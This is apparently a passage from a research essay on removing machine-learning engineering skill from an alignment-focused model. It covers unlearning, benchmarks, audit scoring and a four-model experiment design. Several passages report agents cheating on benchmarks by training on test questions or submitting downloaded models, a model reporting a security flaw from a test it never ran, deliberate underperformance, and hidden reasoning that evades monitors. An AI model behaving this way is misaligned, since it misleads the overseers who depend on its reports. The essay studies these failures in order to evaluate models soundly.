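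Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which tends to be localised, from capabilities, which arise from many pieces of knowledge combined. A model that has forgotten security exploits, for example, might reconstruct them from basic programming concepts. This is one reason they consider unlearning more promising for deleting personal data than for controlling capabilities. They also warn that removing knowledge with both harmful and beneficial uses can leave blind spots. A model that doesn't understand security flaws may fail to notice them. An auditor that doesn't know how training goes wrong could likewise overlook the mistake that gave a model its unwanted goal.

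Siddiqui and colleagues point out that vaccine development depends on virology that could also help someone make a pathogen, and that a model may recover a dangerous capability by combining harmless facts. They count both problems among the open challenges of capability control. They think controls around the finished model, such as filters on its answers, are the best protection against recombination.

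These are arguments about what could happen, and none of the three papers measures how often it does. Reinventing modern training methods might take years, much longer than describing a tiger in one sentence.

### Facts and methods

Some knowledge can't be rebuilt by reasoning. The result of a particular virology experiment, such as which mutation appeared in which strain, doesn't follow from general biology. A model that had never read the result would need a laboratory to find it.

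Machine learning methods are easier to recover because the experiments can be run on a computer. A model can measure whether a new training program reaches the same error with less computing, and with a small network this may take only minutes. An alignment-only model would often have access to a computer, since evaluation design and interpretability both require running code.

Engineering also involves facts that are hard to derive, such as the quirks of a particular chip or the settings that kept a large training run stable. A model with access to the chip could measure its quirks, but it would need a run of similar size to confirm the settings.

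### What a model could work out about training

Suppose a model has lost everything about training neural networks but keeps its mathematics and Python. Someone shows it a tiny network with two weights and asks it to improve the predictions:

h = f(w₁x)
ŷ = w₂h
L = (ŷ − y)²

Here x is the input, f is a fixed curve, ŷ is the prediction, y is the correct answer and L is the error. The chain rule, which any calculus textbook covers, gives the effect of each weight on the error:

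∂L/∂w₂ = 2(ŷ − y) × h
∂L/∂w₁ = 2(ŷ − y) × w₂ × f′(w₁x) × x

Both lines begin with the same factor, so a program can calculate it once at the output and pass it backwards. In a network with many layers, this avoids a great deal of repeated work. A model that was good at calculus could probably derive this procedure, called backpropagation, quickly, but it would have a harder time if nobody had shown it a network or asked the question. The chain rule dates from the seventeenth century, but backpropagation became widely known only in 1986.

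Next the model has to choose a learning rate, η. For a network with a single weight, ŷ = wx, each step multiplies the gap between prediction and answer by 1 − 2ηx². If x is 2, a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks the gap to a fifth of its size, while 0.3 multiplies it by −1.4, so the gap grows with every step. Real networks have no formula this simple, but the model could try 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 in four short runs and keep the best.

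Deep networks are harder. If each of 50 layers shrinks the gradient by a fifth on its way back, the first layer receives 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000014, of the original signal and hardly learns. The model could discover this by printing the gradients. One remedy is the residual connection, in which a layer outputs x + f(x) instead of f(x), so the gradient has a path back that doesn't shrink it. The change takes one line of code, but researchers didn't publish the version that made very deep networks practical until 2015. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, followed in 2017. FlashAttention, which speeds up attention by moving less data in and out of a chip's main memory, came in 2022.

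Those dates probably exaggerate the difficulty. Earlier researchers had slower chips and less data, and few of them worked on neural networks. A model could also run many experiments at once. But each method looks more obvious in hindsight, and a model that had lost the whole subject wouldn't know which of thousands of possible experiments were worth running.

### Twenty forgotten algorithms

The closest experiment concerns computer science in general. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time. They used reinforcement learning, with another model rewarding answers that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. They then gave the models programming problems with time limits that only an efficient method could meet. The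 models could run Python and revise their solutions, and after each failure the same model diagnosed what had gone wrong.

Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm without hints and another 128 with each of two kinds of hint. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded for Gemma-4-12B, the largest of the three models.

| Algorithm | Purpose | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
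|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | Find the stretch of a list with the largest sum | 98.4 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Dijkstra | Find the shortest routes through a network | 88.3 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Prim | Connect all points at the lowest cost | 3.1 | 0 | 93.8 |
| Strassen | Multiply matrices with fewer multiplications | 0 | 0 | 88.3 |
| Hungarian | Assign workers to jobs at the lowest cost | 0 | 0 | 17.2 |

Without hints, the three models recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms between them, all from the 12 that a programming site rates as easier. No model ever recovered the other nine, which include all six rated hardest. Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies matrices, is the closest of the 20 to machine learning engineering, because most of the arithmetic in training a network is matrix multiplication. None of the three models recovered it, even with a general hint.

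Step-by-step hints raised Gemma's average success rate from 35.2 to 73.2 per cent, and it solved at least one problem for every algorithm. The models had evidently kept much of the programming ability they needed but lacked the idea behind each algorithm. If machine learning engineering works the same way, a model may be unable to invent a faster training method but able to use one after reading a description.

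Feedback on its failures helped one of the smaller models succeed more often, but didn't help it recover more of the algorithms. Without feedback, the model explored less and less, and succeeded in 20.5 per cent of attempts. Its own feedback raised the figure to 30.1 per cent, and feedback from a stronger model raised it to 36.6 per cent. In all three cases, it recovered exactly half of the algorithms.

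Zhao and colleagues also found that some ordinary problem solving depends on recall. When they stopped four models from writing words associated with an algorithm's name, without changing the weights, the average success rate fell by 23.2 percentage points. An ordinary model's engineering skill may therefore be a poor guide to how much it could reinvent.

The study doesn't establish how well a model could rebuild an algorithm it had never seen. Zhao and colleagues treat their success rates as approximate upper limits, because unlearning may have left traces that helped the models. But unlearning may also have damaged abilities the models needed. Gemma's average score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2 to 68 per cent afterwards. Zhao and colleagues also tested only small models, and they don't know whether larger ones would behave the same way.

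Zero successes in 128 attempts also doesn't rule out success. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail all 128 about 28 per cent of the time (0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28), and an AI company could run thousands of attempts. In engineering, a model can also keep a partial improvement, such as a change that makes training 2 per cent faster, and build on it, whereas each of these problems required a complete solution. Zhao and colleagues mention FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, systems that combined language models with automatic scoring and beat the best human-designed algorithms on selected tasks. The models in those systems hadn't been made to forget anything, but the results show how much trial and error can achieve when a program can score each attempt.

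A language model trained on old text avoids the problem of leftover traces. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. A few later facts got past the filter, but the model has essentially no knowledge of digital computers. The researchers showed models of this kind some Python functions and gave them 100 attempts at each problem in a programming test. The models solved a small share of the problems, and that share rose slowly with training compute.

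Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This falls far short of reinventing programming, but Levine and colleagues gave their model a much harder task than an alignment-only model would face, since that model would already know Python and modern mathematics and would have to recover only one branch of computing.

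### What an auditor reads

A model doesn't have to invent a method that it can read about. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, could use biology supplied in the prompt. Auditing supplies engineering material in the same way. To find out why a model flatters its users, an auditor may need to read its training code, logs and settings. A codebase of 50,000 lines, at ten tokens a line, is half a million tokens, which fits in the longest prompts that some current models accept. It would contain residual connections, a modern optimiser and any techniques the company has developed itself.

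The developer could show the auditor only part of the code. The data and the rules for rewarding answers are more likely to explain flattery than the code that divides work among chips. But a fault in that code could change a model's behaviour, for example by silently dropping some of the training data, and an auditor that never sees the code can't find the fault.

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, found that unlearning can prevent a model from using material in its prompt. They taught two models facts about invented authors, applied six unlearning methods, and then asked about the facts with the answer in the prompt. On the smaller model, performance fell by 15.5 to 100 per cent. After RMU, which turns internal signals into noise, the model responded to one such question by repeating a meaningless syllable.

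This looks like good protection against recovery from context, but a model that produces nonsense whenever its input contains an optimiser can't audit training code. O'Brien and colleagues faced the same choice. When they added circuit breaking, which also scrambles internal signals, their filtered models resisted answering biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. None of their models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

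Peng and colleagues repaired the damage by adding a third term to the usual unlearning loss:

L = −λ_f × L_forget + λ_r × L_retain + λ_c × D_context

The λs set the weight of each term. D_context measures how far the model's answers differ from the original model's when the prompt contains the forgotten facts. Training reduces this difference, so the model can still use a forgotten fact when the prompt supplies it. With the new term, RMU's score on questions with supplied answers rose from below 0.05 to at least 0.97 out of 1 on both models, and recall without supplied answers hardly changed. A developer could use this to preserve an auditor's ability to read training code, but the auditor could also use that code to do engineering.

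Using a supplied fact is much easier than learning a craft from documents. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn and apply new knowledge from long, realistic contexts, and the best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved only 23.7 per cent of 1,899 tasks. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried twelve ways to help models search the context, reflect or check their answers, and found limited gains. The models often missed local rules. About 77 per cent of the requirements for a correct answer were missing from the question, although almost all could be traced to the context. Training code is full of similar unstated requirements, such as a setting that works only for a certain number of chips. But GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

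Examples don't always restore what a model has unlearned, either. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), five examples from the forget set failed to restore the knowledge in a model with 6 billion parameters. The unlearning method was gradient ascent, which Peng and colleagues found to be one of the most damaging to a model's use of supplied facts, so that damage may explain the failure.

### A slower engineer

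Siddiqui and colleagues reply to the objection that removal is futile because knowledge in large models is so interconnected. They accept that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making a capability harder to recover is still worthwhile, because most realistic attackers have limited resources.

An AI company with an untreated copy of the model doesn't fit that description. But having to reinvent the field first would be a real obstacle for an employee looking for a shortcut, or for a model that starts doing engineering nobody asked for.

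The computation needed to rebuild the skill depends heavily on the scale of the experiments required. A hundred experiments of 10¹⁹ operations each take 10²¹ operations, which is negligible beside a training run of 10²⁶. If a method's benefit appears only in runs of 10²⁴ operations, a hundred experiments take as much computation as the full training run. Small alignment experiments would therefore let the model rediscover methods that work at small scale, but few of those that matter only in very large runs. Limiting the model's computing budget would make the skill harder to rebuild.

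Much of the know-how for large training runs is also probably unpublished. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, gave no details of the model's architecture or training method. A model can't learn unpublished know-how from public papers, and it would be hard to derive from first principles because it includes long records of what failed. But the company's own code and logs contain much of it, and an internal auditor may have to read them.

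A slower researcher may be enough for people who mainly want time. If a model took three months to rebuild the skill, the delay would be about as long as the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested as a possible waiting period. But the delay would apply only once if the model saved its findings in a file, because every later copy could start from those notes instead of from calculus. To preserve the delay, the developer would have to control what the model stores as well as what it reads.

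*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes an experiment that could be adapted to measure the delay. Researchers would make a model unlearn a result and everything that leads to it, give it a permitted set of basic tools, and use an outside check, such as hidden software tests, to decide whether it had derived the result again. For an alignment-only model, they would have to leave the mathematics and programming in place, because the experiment would test what the model can do with them.

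Training a model only on text from before 2012 would be a cleaner test, since the model could know Python and calculus but not the transformer. Researchers could then give it chips and see how efficiently it learned to train a language model. If it approached modern efficiency within weeks, or if larger models needed steadily fewer hints, the recombination argument would be strong. If it stayed near the methods of 2012 after thousands of experiments, removing the skill would delay its return long enough to be useful.

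The score should depend on the cost of training, whichever method the model used. A model that invented its own way to halve that cost would have rebuilt the skill, even if no engineer recognised the method. *Reconstruction* (2026) tests whether a model can recover a paper's idea from the works the paper cites, so it would miss a different idea that worked just as well. *AInstein* (2025) avoids this by scoring separately whether a model solves a research problem and whether it finds the published solution.

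## How would one test whether the removal worked?

Successful removal would leave the model much worse at machine learning engineering, even with a lot of help, but only slightly worse at alignment research. Several benchmarks test engineering, although nobody designed them for this purpose and some are now too easy for the best models. Alignment research has fewer tests, and its conceptual work has no right answers to test against.

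### Benchmarks of machine learning engineering

MLE-bench consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions in which an agent makes predictions from tables, images, text or other data. The agent wins a bronze, silver or gold medal if its predictions reach the corresponding threshold on the human leaderboard (*Praxist*, 2026). *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 57 competitions, or 76 per cent, from one run with a 48-hour budget. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to separate them. MLE-bench isn't saturated yet, since extra time was still producing more medals.

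Medals are a poor way to measure a removal, though. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a competition in which 150 teams share a perfect score, so a submission that scores 0.99996 out of 1 gets no medal. In other competitions, none of the agents tested won a medal, so a model would look no worse after the removal than before it. Medals can also reverse a ranking, as when one agent won gold twice as often as another but ranked 10.4 percentile points lower on average. *MLE-World* relies on the average percentile instead, which would also show a partial loss of skill.

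MLE-bench is made up of Kaggle competitions, and a model can do well in those without knowing how to pretrain a language model or keep thousands of chips working together. If the developer wanted to remove only those large-scale skills, a high score on it wouldn't mean that the removal had failed.

RE-Bench is closer to the work done at an AI company. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) built it at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. It has seven open-ended research engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program for graphics chips, and compares agents with human experts. The best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored slightly higher when both had eight. Current agents would probably do far better.

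PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a machine learning paper by writing all the code itself. The best agent at the time scored 21 per cent, but that result is too old to show whether the test is now saturated. PaperBench would be useful for testing a removal because the agent can read the method in the paper. A treated model that did badly on RE-Bench and well on PaperBench would have lost its knowledge of methods but kept the ability to use them.

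*PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours and one chip to improve a small base model, meaning one that has only been through pretraining. The versions post-trained by the models' own developers average 51.1 per cent across seven tests. In a more recent experiment with one base model, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average from 4.5 to 36.5 per cent, which closed 79 per cent of the gap to the developer's version at 44.8 per cent. The agent's version was better than the developer's at calling software tools but far worse at creative writing. A developer who wants an alignment-only model to still be able to do small fine-tuning jobs would count a high score on this kind of test as a success.

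Anthropic's training speed-up task is the closest of these to the forget set. It measures how many times faster an agent can make a small language model train, provided the result passes correctness tests. Anthropic reports an average speed-up of about 70-fold for Claude Mythos 5 and 4-fold for Claude Opus 4. The score has no upper limit, so it can keep distinguishing between strong models.

None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can fix a failing training run on thousands of chips. An AI company could test this by giving the model the logs from one of the company's past failed runs and asking for the cause, which its engineers already know.

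### Why Anthropic stopped relying on its tasks

The speed-up task belongs to a suite that Anthropic once used to rule out dangerous ability in AI research. The company could be confident that a model that failed the tasks couldn't accelerate research much. Mythos 5 beats the top human threshold on all but one of the tasks. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic therefore says that it no longer uses the results to decide whether a model has crossed its capability threshold for AI research. It still publishes some of them for comparison.

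| Task | Mythos 5's result | Human work that Anthropic considers equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a program for AI chips | 431-fold | 300-fold is 40 hours |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 70-fold | Over 4-fold is 4 to 8 hours |
| Forecast a time series | Error of 4.51 | Error below 5.3 is 40 hours |
| Train a four-legged robot to move | Score of 29.5 | Score above 12 is 4 hours |
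| Write a compiler | 85.3 per cent of complex tests passed | 90 per cent is 40 hours |

Anthropic now relies mainly on its experience of using the model. It found that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, and gave examples from 886 everyday uses in which the model did worse than a competent person would have. Using 38 of its hardest software tasks, METR could not find the limit of Mythos 5's ability. Models are also nearing the top scores on newer, harder tests. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes a report that Mythos 5.2 "nearly saturates" a long internal task of which earlier models had solved between half and three quarters.

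Tests that are too easy for the best models could still be useful for a model that has undergone the removal. If such a model failed a task that takes a person four hours, the developer could again be fairly confident that it wouldn't accelerate AI research much. But a partial removal may not show up on a test with a maximum score, because a model with twice the skill needed for full marks could lose half of it and still get full marks.

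A company could also measure what the model does in real work. Anthropic uses internal records, including messages between staff, to estimate how much of its AI research Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task while a person supervises. The share was 26 per cent in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If a company calculated this share separately for alignment projects and engineering projects, a successful removal should lower only the engineering figure. But employees would first have to use the treated model for some time, and they might stop giving it engineering work as soon as they heard it was bad at engineering.

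### Planted flaws and designed tests

Researchers can test auditing skill by training a known flaw into a model and asking the auditor to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this with human auditors in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to have a hidden goal, and three of four teams discovered it. A test for an alignment-only model would need dozens of flawed models, along with sound ones to measure how often the auditor raises false alarms.

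Everyday use of Mythos 5 produced both kinds of error. Anthropic describes a case in which the model was monitoring a software release and reported no sign of errors, having checked for only one kind. When the fault came to light, it underestimated the number of errors by a factor of 20. In another case, it reported a security problem on the basis of a test that it had never run. A simple score takes account of both:

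audit score = (share of flawed models caught) − (share of sound models accused)

An auditor that correctly flags 40 of 50 flawed models and wrongly flags 10 of 50 sound ones scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An auditor that flags every model scores 1 − 1 = 0.

The flaws should also differ in how they can be found. Talking to a model might reveal that it flatters its users, while other flaws may show up only in the training code. A treated model would probably keep its ability to find the first kind longer than the second, and a single average score could hide this difference.

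To check whether the treated model can still design evaluations, researchers can have it write a test for deception, for example, and then run the test on 20 models, ten of which they have trained to deceive. A good test gives the deceptive models worse scores than the honest ones and produces similar results when repeated. Researchers should include some models that deceive only in unusual situations, because almost any test will catch a model that lies all the time.

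### Conceptual work

Conceptual work is harder to test because nobody has a complete list of the dangers a threat model should mention. Suppose a company plans to penalise a model for long reasoning and asks for a threat model. An untreated system might warn that the penalty rewards the model for leaving steps out of its written reasoning, which would make its plans harder to monitor. A treated system that no longer understands how penalties affect training might omit this danger and instead write a true, well-argued report about theft, jailbreaks and flattery.

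A loss of this kind is the hardest failure to detect. Code that doesn't work eventually crashes, and an auditor that misses a planted flaw scores lower on the test. But readers will notice a missing argument only if they have already thought of it, and readers who could reliably do that wouldn't need the model. The company might then go ahead with the penalty because its alignment assistant had raised no objection.

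Current models' weaknesses would make a new weakness even harder to notice. On an open-ended research task, METR saw Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success and which information to focus on. Chemists who tested the model for Anthropic found that it presented calculated quantities with equal confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or made them up. They could tell the difference only by recalculating the figures, and conceptual arguments seldom contain figures that anyone can recalculate.

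Experts could compare reports by the treated and untreated models without knowing which was which, but they would need a lot of patience. If they preferred the untreated model's report 55 per cent of the time, when 50 per cent would mean no difference, the number of comparisons needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference (at the usual 5 per cent significance level) is roughly

(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 780

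Fewer than 50 blind comparisons would be enough to detect a preference of 70 per cent. The method can therefore expose a severe loss of conceptual ability, but a small one could easily go undetected.

Researchers could build a partial answer key by collecting the arguments that several models make about the same plan and having experts discard the bad ones. They could then count how many of the remaining arguments each model found. If the untreated model usually makes an argument and the treated model never does, that is good evidence of a loss. Researchers could also insert a false step into a sound safety case and see whether the model finds it. Neither method would reveal a danger that all the models and experts had missed, and finding a mistake in somebody else's argument is easier than thinking of a new danger.

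### An experiment with four models

A full experiment needs an untouched model, a filtered one, an unlearned one and a smaller ordinary one. The untouched model is the baseline. The filtered model has the same size and training recipe, minus engineering text and practice on machine learning tasks. The unlearned model starts as a copy of the untouched one, and the developer then trains the engineering skill out of it. The smaller model gets the full recipe, and the developer chooses its size so that it is about as bad at engineering as the filtered and unlearned models. The developer would probably train several small models and estimate the right size from their scores.

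All four then take the same engineering and alignment tests. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Alignment | Engineering | Engineering after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 80 | 80 | 82 |
| Filtered | 70 | 40 | 48 |
| Unlearned | 70 | 40 | 74 |
| Smaller, ordinary | 40 | 40 | 46 |

The smaller model is the essential control because it is the cheap alternative. Anyone who wants an assistant that is poor at engineering can simply use a weaker model, much as Anthropic did when it made Fable 5 hand blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Removal is worth its cost only if the treated model is better at alignment research than an ordinary model with the same engineering skill. In the table, both treated models pass this test before further training, by 70 points to 40. They have kept three quarters of the advantage that the larger model had in alignment:

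share kept = (treated − smaller) ÷ (untouched − smaller) = (70 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.75

Without a smaller ordinary model as a control, a bad result could look like a good one. Suppose the removal lowered a large model's engineering score from 80 to 40 and its alignment score from 80 to 50. The removal would seem selective because the engineering score fell further. But if the alignment tests were easier than the engineering tests, a smaller ordinary model might score 40 on engineering and 55 on alignment. The developer would then have paid to make a large model that was worse at alignment than a small one.

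The comparison should also allow for running costs. If training compute grows with the square of a model's size, a model trained with 1 per cent of the compute is a tenth of the size and costs roughly a tenth as much to run. It could attempt an audit about ten times for the price of one attempt by the treated model. Repeated attempts help most when someone can check the answer, so the lower running cost would matter more in auditing than in conceptual work.

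The experiment would have to be fairly large. With 100 audits per model, a difference between 80 and 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the developer couldn't be sure that the treated model had got worse. With 400 audits, the margin is about 6 points. Two of the four models also need a full pretraining run. Training each kind of model more than once would show how much of any difference was due to chance, but would cost more.

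### Testing under best effort

The treated model's engineering score is weak evidence of removal until testers have tried hard to raise it. The most important way to do this is to train the model further on papers, code and practice tasks. In the table, this training barely helps the filtered model, but the unlearned model regains most of its skill, a sign that its first score of 40 meant the skill had been suppressed rather than removed. The smaller model needs the same training, because the treated models should be compared with what a determined user could get from the smaller one.

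Researchers should also test the model with access to documents, such as textbooks on large-scale training and the company's own code, and report those results separately from the results without them. A model that needs a manual for every step is less worrying than one that has relearned the subject, but it may still be capable of skilled engineering.

Tools can matter as much as the choice of model. *Pro² Agent* reports that three systems built on Gemini 3 Pro Preview won medals in 50.7, 56.0 and 62.7 per cent of MLE-bench competitions, though the third had more computing power than the second. *AutoTrainess* (2026) gave agents special tools for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation, and on PostTrainBench these agents consistently did better than agents with only a command line. A developer who tested a treated model with basic software could mistake the effect of poor tools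 for a successful removal.

A short time limit can be just as misleading. *ScienceFlow* (2026) won medals in 35 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions within four hours, but in 54 by the end, counting the best of three runs in each competition. Some models also stop before their time is up. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged a 33-fold speed-up on Anthropic's training task, compared with 51-fold for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 typically made one round of further improvements, judged the result good enough and stopped. Its best attempts came close to its predecessor's best, so the skill was probably still there. If Opus 4.8 had been a treated model, researchers could easily have mistaken its lower average for a partial removal. Researchers should therefore look at the best attempts as well as the average, and tell the model to keep going.

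The hardware also has to be the same for every model. Anthropic discovered that earlier runs of its training task had used different processors, which affected the speeds it measured. Correcting for this raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's measured speed-up from 22-fold to 36-fold and Opus 4.6's from 30-fold to 31-fold, which put Sonnet ahead.

Cheating can make a successful removal look like a failure. Agents in *PostTrainBench* sometimes trained on the test questions or downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own work. A treated model could score well this way with hardly any engineering skill, so researchers should let it read papers but not download trained models, and should check how it got its results. A model might also underperform on purpose, so a low score alone doesn't prove that the skill is gone.

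The alignment tests need the same tools, documents and time. Otherwise an auditor that only lacked time might seem damaged by the removal, and the developer might abandon a method that had worked.
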